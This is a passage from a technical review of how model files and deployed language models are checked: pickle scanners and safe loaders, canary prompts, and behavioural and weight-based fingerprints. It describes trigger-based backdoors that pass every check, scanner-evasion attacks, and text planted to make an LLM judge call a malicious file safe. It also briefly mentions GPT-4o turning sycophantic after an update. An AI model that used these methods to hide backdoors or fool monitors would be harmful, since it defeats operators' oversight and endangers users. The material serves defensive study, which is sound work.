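Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones. Nearly all of the malicious models came from earlier searches of Hugging Face. The tools were ModelScan, the weights-only loader, PickleBall and ModelTracer, which loads a model and monitors it for suspicious requests to the operating system, such as one to open a network connection.

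| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Benign models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | List of forbidden system requests | 44 | 252 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 75 | 236 |
| Weights-only loader | One list of permitted functions | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 | 201 |

The weights-only loader and PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models, while the two tools that use blocklists missed 9 and 40. Qin and colleagues later concluded that one of the 84 was harmless, which barely changes the result.

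PyTorch's default weights-only loader rejected 95 benign models, all from four of the 16 libraries in the test: flair, PyAnnote (for audio) and two versions of YOLO (for finding objects in images). A company that used only the other 12 libraries could have kept the default without losing any benign models. Of these rejected models, PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 from flair but only 19 of the 63 from YOLO, partly because some YOLO files refer to the same function by inconsistent names.

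Another reason for the perfect scores is that the attacks in the test called plainly dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although they knew of no such attack. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) reported an attack that went undetected in 63% of tests across five tools. It also got past PyTorch's weights-only loader, which stopped only 39 of 1,000 files. The attack works only if the victim also installs software from the attacker.

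### When a scanner gives no answer

Most evaluations count a scanner's right and wrong answers, but a scanner can also crash, run out of time or not support the file. In *BEYOND F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay (2026) counted these outcomes separately when they tested three scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files. They grouped near-identical files, which left 70 malicious and 65 benign groups.

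ModelScan returned results for only 67 of the 135 groups. All 67 were correct, so a score based only on those results would be perfect. But it identified just 22 of the 70 malicious groups and failed to finish scanning the other 48.

A server that loads every file the scanner hasn't flagged, including those with unfinished scans, would have let through 48 of the 70 malicious groups. Rejecting every file without a clean result, as JFrog advises, would have blocked all 70, but also 20 of the 65 benign groups. Rejecting benign files is inconvenient but much less dangerous than loading malicious ones.

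Another scanner, ModelAudit, finished every scan and caught all 70 malicious groups, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. Fickling, a scanner that permits very few functions, flagged every benign group on which it gave a verdict. The warnings had some basis, since the benign files used custom instructions that could have run code. But a company that got a warning about nearly every model would soon ignore them. Rejecting a file when any of the three scanners flagged it gave the same result as using ModelAudit alone.

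### Looking at how a file uses a function

False alarms are common because many functions have both harmless and harmful uses. Python's getattr, for example, looks up part of an object by name. YOLO model files use it to rebuild the model, but attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions. A scanner that checks only the function's name has to flag both uses or neither.

Qin and colleagues built DITTO to examine what a file does with each function. DITTO lets the normal software, such as PyTorch, begin opening the file, then takes over and simulates the same instructions that a real load would run. When an instruction would import or call a function that isn't on PyTorch's permitted list, DITTO records the instruction without carrying it out. It discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as either just rebuilding a model or doing something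 else.

In a test on 959 benign and 92 malicious models, DITTO detected all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of seven benign ones, a false positive rate of 0.7%. PickleScan's false positive rate was 28.7%. PickleScan detected every malicious model it could scan, but it couldn't scan 18 of the files, including seven that researchers had built to exploit differences between scanners and loaders. DITTO took about four seconds per model, while the older tools took a quarter of a second or less.

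DITTO's accuracy depends on which model acts as its judge. These results came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. With DeepSeek, seven of the 20 false alarms in three runs occurred because the judge described a file as harmless but labelled it malicious. An attacker could also put text in the file to get the judge to label it safe. This failed in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

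Qin and colleagues also show that hub warnings are a poor measure of how much malware exists. Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe" in the popular new repositories they studied. They inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Much larger totals need similar caution. By April 2025, Protect AI, one of Hugging Face's scanning partners, had counted 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). An "issue" in this count may be no more than a function that could be misused.

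### Flaws in loaders advertised as safe

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano examined two loaders that are presented as secure and restore a complete model, including its structure. One was the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used machine-learning library. The other was Skops, a Hugging Face library for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a toolkit for simpler kinds of machine learning.

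Both describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format that contains no instructions. But the loader creates the Python objects named in the description, so safety depends on how well it checks those names. The team found six previously unknown flaws, three in each library, all of which let a malicious model run code. In some cases the loader checked one part of the description but acted on another, and in others it accepted an older format without applying the newer protections.

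The developers have fixed all six, but fixes reach users slowly. Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer releases. Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. It reasoned that "models are code", so loading an untrusted one is like running an untrusted program. New loading flaws continue to appear. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) described one that let malicious models run code.

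Several weeks after the flaws became public, the Milan team also uploaded its malicious test models to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, to see whether the hub's scanners would catch them. Hugging Face labelled two of the Skops models "Safe", although none of its scanners could analyse that format. One scanner returned "not a model" and another "No issue", and the site treated the absence of a warning as a clean result. Hugging Face also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe" because it contained a custom function, even though the function did nothing.

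Labels like these affect how people behave. The team surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running certain code. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5. With it on, the average rose to 7.8, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners. The sample is small, but the responses clearly point towards greater trust in features that the same study had just defeated.

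### What to rely on when loading a file

The evidence favours restricting what a loader can do over trying to recognise bad files. A scanner has to detect every trick an attacker might use and read each file exactly as the loader will, whereas a restricted loader only has to reject whatever it doesn't need. Restricted loaders can still have flaws, as those in Keras and Skops did, and the risk grows with the number of things a format can express. Safetensors is the safest of the four defences because its loader does very little.

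A company can reduce the risk by choosing safetensors where it is available, leaving remote code turned off and keeping the loading software up to date. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the company can open it with the weights-only loader on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data, then save the weights as safetensors. A scanner is still worth running as an extra check, provided the server rejects any file the scanner can't read.

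None of these file checks examines what the weights have learned, and Kellas and colleagues explicitly leave backdoors in the weights outside the scope of PickleBall. If a publisher trained a model to insert security holes into code whenever a certain company's name appeared, the file would pass every scanner described here, and converting it from pickle to safetensors would preserve the backdoor.

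## Canary prompts: replaying known inputs before a model goes live

In a canary check, the operator sends a newly loaded model a fixed set of inputs, called canary prompts, and compares the outputs with those recorded earlier from a trusted copy. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the server does not start. This check can catch a checkpoint that gives nonsense answers, which a file scanner can miss because it never runs the model.

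### Recording and replaying the answers

Suppose a company has tested Qwen3.5-4B on one machine and wants to run it on fifty. On the first machine, the company sends the model a few hundred prompts with the temperature at zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token at each step instead of sampling. It saves the answers and the probability the model gave to each token. It then sends the same prompts to each of the fifty servers after the server loads the weights and before it receives users' requests.

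*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a small version of this with ten factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and four recorded answers to each. During a test, the software adds two of the questions to a prompt and flags a reply if its meaning is too far from every recorded answer. The answers are easy to check, but almost any language model can answer such questions, so a server running the wrong model would probably pass. Token probabilities provide more information, because two models may both answer "Paris" but one might give it a probability of 99.9% and the other 97%.

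Once two answers differ by a single token, the later probabilities are no longer comparable, because each model is continuing a different text. The checker can avoid this by feeding the recorded answer to the new server and reading the probability it assigns to each recorded token. This is also quicker, because models often process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate it, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*. A few canaries should still make the server write its own answer, because the code that picks each token can also have faults.

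### Why honest servers disagree

Two servers with identical weights can give different outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token, and how a GPU splits the long sums into blocks depends on the hardware and the workload.

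The workload changes constantly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traced most of the variation in answers to the changing size of the batch, rather than to the common explanation that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. Batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it was run 1,000 times on the same input at temperature zero.

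Some canaries produce much more stable outputs than others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on NVIDIA and Huawei processors. They batched each test question with different random questions and compared the token probabilities across runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was similar for every model.

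A question with one obvious answer should produce the same text on any server running the unmodified model, but it is probably also the least likely to reveal a slight change in the weights. An open-ended request produces many near ties between tokens, so either tampering or harmless rounding can change the output. A check that compares only text should use questions with obvious answers. One that compares probabilities can use both kinds of prompt, provided it allows more variation for probabilities in the middle of the range.

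### Reproducible inference since 2025

Thinking Machines Lab also released GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. SGLang, a serving program similar to vLLM, adopted them within two weeks. vLLM also has a reproducible mode, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature.

These modes slow the server down because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each sum. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites throughput losses of up to 52% for Llama 3 models, and *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. The slowdown also affects users who don't need reproducible answers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput for a batch of eleven simultaneous requests fell by 56%, even though only one of them required a reproducible answer.

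A load-time check can mostly avoid this drawback because no users are connected yet, so the operator can send the canaries in the same batches every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results from ordinary vLLM with no special settings when the inputs, GPU model, software versions, quantization and division of the model among GPUs all stayed the same. A company with identical servers could therefore treat any difference as a fault.

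An exact record is valid for only one configuration. *BlockLock* (2026), for example, guarantees identical outputs only for a fixed combination of hardware, software and precision. A company with several types of GPU would need a record for each, and may have to record all the answers again after a software update. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical outputs across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but only for the model's linear layers, which are one part of the calculation.

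### Setting the tolerance

Where exact comparison isn't practical, the operator has to decide how much difference to allow, and Karvonen and colleagues give a method for this. The operator runs the server's answer through a trusted copy of the model to find which token that copy would have chosen at each position. If the server chose the same token, the score for that position is zero. Otherwise, the score is how much higher the trusted copy rated its own token than the server's. The operator averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator scores honest servers with different GPUs and setups.

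On honest servers, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit version of a model from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect because they often left over 95% of the tokens the same. Storing only the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, for example, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

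A tolerance that allows for mixed hardware can also hide real faults. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between NVIDIA A100 and H200 GPUs hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the checker used the average score. The checker could detect the same change when the server and the trusted copy ran on matching hardware. Giving more weight to rare, large differences also helped it detect small faults.

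An operator with white-box access can compare the model's internal activity as well as its output tokens. Karvonen and colleagues compressed the activity at each token into a short list of numbers and compared the lists. This method gives evidence even when the tokens match, and it exposed 4-bit quantization after two tokens. It can't replace comparing answers, because it doesn't test how the server picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

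Calibration can't determine which differences are acceptable. Hugging Face's software and vLLM were supposed to be running the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the deviations with Hugging Face's software were about as large as those from the 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an operator deliberately make a small change it would accept, measure the effect and set the threshold at that level.

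### How many canaries a check needs

Let p be the share of prompts for which a change in the model pushes the answer outside the tolerance. A randomly chosen canary misses the change with probability 1 − p, and n independent canaries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one notices is therefore:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

An operator needs 299 canaries for a 95% chance of detecting a change that alters 1% of answers, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. With ten canaries, the operator would detect the same change less than 10% of the time. If a change alters a small fraction p of answers, a 95% chance of detection takes roughly 3/p canaries, so a change that affects 0.1% of answers takes about 3,000.

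The formula is valid only if the operator draws the canaries at random from prompts like those its users send. If a fault affects only Python code, 299 general-knowledge questions may not reveal it.

For a backdoor with a narrow trigger, p is too small for adding canaries to help. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^5, or about 3.4 × 10^22, different five-token strings. If the trigger is exactly one of them, a million random five-token canaries would have about a 3 in 10^17 chance of including it. Some backdoors also respond to strings similar to their trigger, which improves the odds, but the operator would still need a canary close to an unknown phrase.

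### Faults that canaries catch

Ordinary faults tend to affect many answers, so a few canaries can detect them. A badly corrupted weight file or a broken tokenizer may garble almost everything the model writes, so the first canary would fail.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of two less obvious faults on Qwen2.5-7B. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed 33.3% of the outputs, and inserting an instruction through the chat template changed 77.5%. At those rates, ten random canaries would catch the wrong temperature 98% of the time, and three would catch the altered template 99% of the time. The study's hash check missed both changes because it did not cover the sampling settings or the template.

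A checker that compares exact answers can also easily detect a wrong version. Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B gave identical outputs on 37.5% of a set of test prompts. Five such prompts would reveal a swap between the two models more than 99% of the time. However, these prompts were selected to tell models apart, so ordinary canaries might do worse.

Similar faults occur in commercial services. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B and found that two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template with an older system prompt. This probably explained much of the difference between the two companies' answers and the reference. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the server from choosing the most likely tokens, and the model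 sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. Hashing the weights would not reveal such a fault, because it lies in the software that runs the model.

Canaries have to take the same route as users' requests to catch such faults. A canary that sets its own temperature, for instance, can't reveal a wrong default on the server. Canaries that test only the first few words of an answer may also miss an intermittent fault. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens, and in the hardest case, their improved scoring needed 10,000 tokens to detect it reliably.

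### Correct answers from a tampered system

Su and colleagues also tested whether a grader could recognise a tampered system from its answers. They made six altered versions of a working system, each with one change. They replaced the model, altered the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), made a restricted tool look safe, added instructions to the documents the system looked up, changed the record of its software dependencies, or edited the text after the model had written it. In each of nine runs, they gave 120 tasks to the clean system and to each altered version, which produced 7,560 answers in total.

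One grader applied fixed rules, and the other two were the language models Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The table gives the percentage of answers each grader accepted.

| System | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Different model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| Altered system prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Altered tools | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Altered documents | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
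| Altered dependencies | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Edited output | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six altered systems | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

The better graders accepted more of the tampered answers because most of those answers were correct. Su and colleagues explain that a more capable grader is better at recognising a correct answer, but this doesn't help it notice that the system has changed. In one pair, the substitute model scored higher than the original, at 100% against 92.8%. Asking GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering didn't help. It flagged 54.0% of the clean system's answers and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt.

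Some of these results are weak evidence about the graders' skill. Changing the dependency record had almost no effect on the answers, so the graders had nothing to detect. Their task also differed from a canary check, which tests whether an answer is the same as before. A smaller model might give a correct answer in different words, which a grader should accept but a replay would flag.

Su and colleagues tried scoring canary tasks separately but marked the answers against fixed rules. With a pass mark of 80%, the check rejected all six altered systems and also the clean one, which scored only 75.9%. Lowering the pass mark to 70% let the clean system through, along with two of the altered ones. Comparing answers with a record of the clean system's own answers would avoid this problem, since the system wouldn't lose marks for mistakes it had always made.

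Comparing outputs with recorded answers still can't detect tampering that has no effect on the test prompts. Su and colleagues added a harmful instruction to the system prompt that applied only when a trigger appeared. On the ordinary tasks, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system made all the same decisions as the clean system. On 58 prompts with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. The larger Qwen2.5-14B followed the hidden instruction every time.

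They also proved a limit that applies to every grader. Let ε be the average difference between the clean and tampered systems' output distributions on the test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. With N random samples, a test's chance of raising an alarm is at most Nε higher on the tampered system than on the clean one. If ε is zero, the test can do no better than guessing, however many samples it takes. When outputs are reproducible and the tolerance is zero, ε equals p in the canary formula.

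Su and colleagues detected a hidden instruction in the system prompt by hashing the prompt, without asking the model any test questions. When they put the instruction in the chat template, which their list of hashes did not cover, both the hash check and the output tests missed it.

### Why benchmark scores are a weak substitute

An operator who checks only that a model still gets its usual benchmark scores, without comparing its output to recorded answers, could miss a backdoor. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those scores changed in 18 backdoored models made from three small open ones. The average over seven multiple-choice benchmarks rose by 0.07 percentage points. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.43%. In tests where the models had to write out answers or follow instructions, average scores fell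 by no more than 1.7 points. The largest average drop for any one of the three models was 2.6 points, in mathematics.

A benchmark score can also hide changes that a replay would show. If five answers become wrong and five others become right, the score stays the same, but a question-by-question comparison shows ten differences. A very narrow edit can still go undetected in that comparison, as Tanveer's change to Phi-2 did.

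### Secret, rotating and task-specific canaries

An attacker who knows the canaries can train an altered model to give the recorded answers to those prompts. The formula then no longer applies, because the attacker has chosen changes that leave those answers intact. Keeping the canaries secret prevents this.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) proposes a compromise for people who use a model through a provider's website and can't hash its weights. Anyone could repeat the check with a public set of prompts, while a private set, replaced from time to time, would serve as canaries. If a provider changed the model and tuned it to pass the public prompts, the private ones could still reveal the change.

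Ristea and Mavroudis don't consider the provider's own labels a reliable alternative. Some OpenAI responses have included a code, called a system fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. The researchers collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, using the same prompt and settings. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each of six model names, and even names tied to a dated version had no stable code.

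A company that loads its own models can keep its canaries private more easily, since the publisher never sees them. Rotating them takes more work, because every new prompt needs a recorded answer. The company has to either keep a trusted, runnable copy of the model or record a large reserve of answers at the start and use a random selection each time.

Keeping the canaries secret is most useful against an attacker whose change affects many prompts and who needs to know which ones to leave unaffected. Secrecy doesn't increase p. An attacker with a five-token trigger doesn't need to know the canaries, because none of them is likely to contain it. Ristea and Mavroudis similarly accept that probes can reveal unintended changes but can't prove a model's identity when someone has optimised against the probes.

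Task-specific canaries can increase p for some attacks. A bank could use past loan applications that contain its name, its usual document formats and recent dates. If someone later swapped in a model with a backdoor triggered by the bank's name, many of those canaries would activate it, and the model's answers would no longer match the recorded ones.

If the publisher had planted that backdoor before the bank made its record, the harmful answers would be in the record too. The bank could discover the problem only by judging the answers when it first recorded them, for example by checking whether the model rejected sound applications. That review might catch a blatant backdoor triggered by the bank's name, but it would miss one whose trigger never appears in the canaries, even if the bank kept them secret.

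## Behavioural fingerprints: testing whether a model is the one it claims to be

A canary check needs a record made from a trusted copy, which a company may not have. Suppose it has downloaded a stranger's conversion of Qwen3.5-4B and can reach the genuine model only through a provider's website, which returns sampled text without token probabilities. The company can still collect answers from both and test whether they could plausibly come from the same model. It can do this by comparing their behavioural fingerprints, which are statistical summaries of a model's outputs.

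A model's name doesn't show which version is running, even when nobody is cheating. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of GPT-4o, which became unusually agreeable in April 2025 after a training update. OpenAI reversed the change within four days, and the model had the same name throughout.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt, so one mismatch doesn't show that two models differ. A two-sample test accounts for this variation. The checker sends the same prompts to the reference model and the suspect model, several times each, and computes a distance between the two sets of answers. It then estimates how large that distance would be by chance. One way is to pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random groups, measure the distance between the groups, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real distance exceeds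 95% of the shuffled ones, the checker concludes that the models differ. This threshold gives a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are the same.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied this test to language models. They scored the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token. The distance between the two models is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the suspect model's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. This distance is about zero when the models are identical.

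With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, meaning it detected the change in about three-quarters of trials. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which most users would accept. It caught every swap to a different model in the experiments except some between Llama models, where power fell to about 75%.

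Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 deviated from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test can't identify the cause, which might be quantization, a badly implemented setting or a different model.

### Later tests

Much of the later work deals with variation among honest providers, who choose their own temperature, system prompt and repetition penalties, all of which change the model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats all of these choices as legitimate and looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. When the threshold was loose enough to accept every honest configuration, Gao and colleagues' test, using 200 requests, never detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model.

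*API-TAIL* instead runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model and measures how improbable the answer is under that model. It adjusts the temperature to account for any shift that affects the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very improbable. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 settings, the method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, it never caught the substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) addresses the same problem and also tries to estimate the share of diverted requests and identify the substitute.

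A company that loads one checkpoint on its own server needs this testing less, because it controls the settings and every request goes to the same weights.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests for changes with fewer tokens by using prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so a model that alternated between two answers begins to give only one. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit on a tied prompt, while the change becomes almost undetectable on a prompt with a single top token.

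Their method asks five such prompts three times each and reads one token per answer. On a benchmark of small changes to open models, it reached an accuracy score (AUC) of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.88 for $67. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 commercial services, Chauvin and colleagues saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

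Such a test is meant to react to any change, including harmless ones, so it suits a company checking whether a service has changed at all since last week. It is less useful for deciding whether a quantized conversion is still basically Qwen. A company with the weights can also read the two probabilities directly instead of sampling to find out whether they are tied.

### Asking for a random number

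Tests can also use much less text. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) relies on language models being bad at random choices. When asked 30 times in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

The full method has ten questions. Eight ask for something random: a number from 1 to 100, a number from 1 to 10, a letter, a word, a colour, an animal, a city and a coin flip. The other two ask for a favourite number and a favourite colour. Bruckner put each question in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations. He asked each one 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times for expensive models, and told the model to reply in one word. The fingerprint is the set of 40 tables showing how often each answer appeared.

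To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of the two models' answers that equal i, and let mᵢ be the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. The distance for one question is:

**½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)**

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. In the following example, which uses invented counts, each model names a number from 1 to 10 twenty times.

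| Answer | Reference | Suspect | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 (0.75) | 5 (0.25) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 (0.25) | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 (0.75) | 0.375 |

The reference's sum is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(2), or 0.689. The suspect's is 0.25 × log₂(0.5) + 0.75 × log₂(2), or 0.5. Adding half of each gives a distance of 0.594. Shuffling these 40 answers into two random groups would give a distance of about 0.04 on average, and more than 0.11 only about one time in twenty, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the suspect had output 7 fourteen times and 3 six times, its distance from the reference would be 0.002.

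One question can mislead, since two unrelated models may both like the number 7, so Bruckner averages the distance over all the questions. He set the threshold by experiment on 165 models. For genuine pairs, he split each model's answers in half and compared the halves. For impostors, he compared half of one model's answers with half of another's, which gave 27,060 pairs. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the check rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors. It falls as the checker asks more questions:

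| Questions used (of 40) | Queries to the suspect | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

These figures are probably optimistic for a company comparing its own server with somebody else's, because both halves of each genuine pair came from the same collection. When Bruckner compared the same model at two providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 provider pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of impostor pairs. Some of those providers may have been serving an altered model, but Bruckner could not rule out harmless causes.

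Even at 7.3%, a server that refused to start after every failed test would reject about 73 of every 1,000 genuine models. The method works better as a quick first test, followed by a closer comparison for any model that fails. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, because their final word is no longer a direct sample. These include some of the models a company would most want to check.

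Bruckner found one possible case of mistaken identity. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. That is almost the same as the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers, which was 0.140. He presents this as a statistical finding and doesn't accuse the company of anything.

However, fingerprints of this kind are unreliable for identifying a model's ancestry. Bruckner's method named the correct model family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. It placed one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models closer to Qwen than to any Llama model, although NVIDIA had built it from Llama 3.3.

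### Testing whether one model descends from another

Ancestry matters because a derived model can inherit its parent's vulnerabilities, and because some backdoor detectors need the base model's weights for comparison. A publisher may say that a checkpoint is a fine-tuned version of a well-known base model. On model-sharing sites this statement is optional and nobody verifies it, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). A false statement would give those detectors the wrong reference model.

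*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models share ancestry by comparing their weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. Training starts from random numbers, so if two developers train models separately, the 17th unit in one has no special connection to the 17th in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order, so they still correspond to those in the original model.

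The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then uses a rank correlation to measure how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, so the checker can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close by chance. The checker then combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

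Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The p-values for related pairs were too small for the software to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training. In a separate test, the researchers confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

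Comparing outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2, but the output probabilities of two independently trained models were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

Somebody who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the basic test by reordering the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. So Zhu and colleagues built a second version that doesn't rely on the stored order. It matches one model's units to the other's twice, using two sets of values that any reordering should affect in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but it separated related from unrelated models in all their tests, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and they used it to identify which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller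 Llama 3.2 3B.

Quantization changes nearly every stored number slightly, but it seems to leave this sort of evidence intact. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) perfectly separated quantized, pruned and fine-tuned descendants from independent models. The benchmarks used GPT-2 and other small networks, and a case study covered ten public Llama 2 checkpoints. The paper's score treats a distilled model, which learns from another model's outputs, as unrelated to its teacher, because it inherits the teacher's behaviour but not its weights.

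*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) requires only black-box access. It reduces open-ended answers to a fixed set of choices and tests whether the suspect model makes the same choices as its claimed ancestor. Across 770 pairs of models, it detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by how it recognises requests it should refuse. They ran about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each prompt. In each layer, they subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaled the resulting vector to length one. They averaged these vectors over the middle layers to get the model's refusal vector. They measured the similarity of two models by the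 cosine of the angle between their refusal vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Change to the base model | Similarity of refusal vectors |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Removal of safety training | about 0.5 |
| None (independently trained model) | below 0.1 |

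In their main test, Xu and Sheng matched all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six. That test didn't include pruning, which removes weights. A pruned Llama model had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other members of its family, though this is still above the 0.2 cutoff they suggest for rejecting unrelated models.

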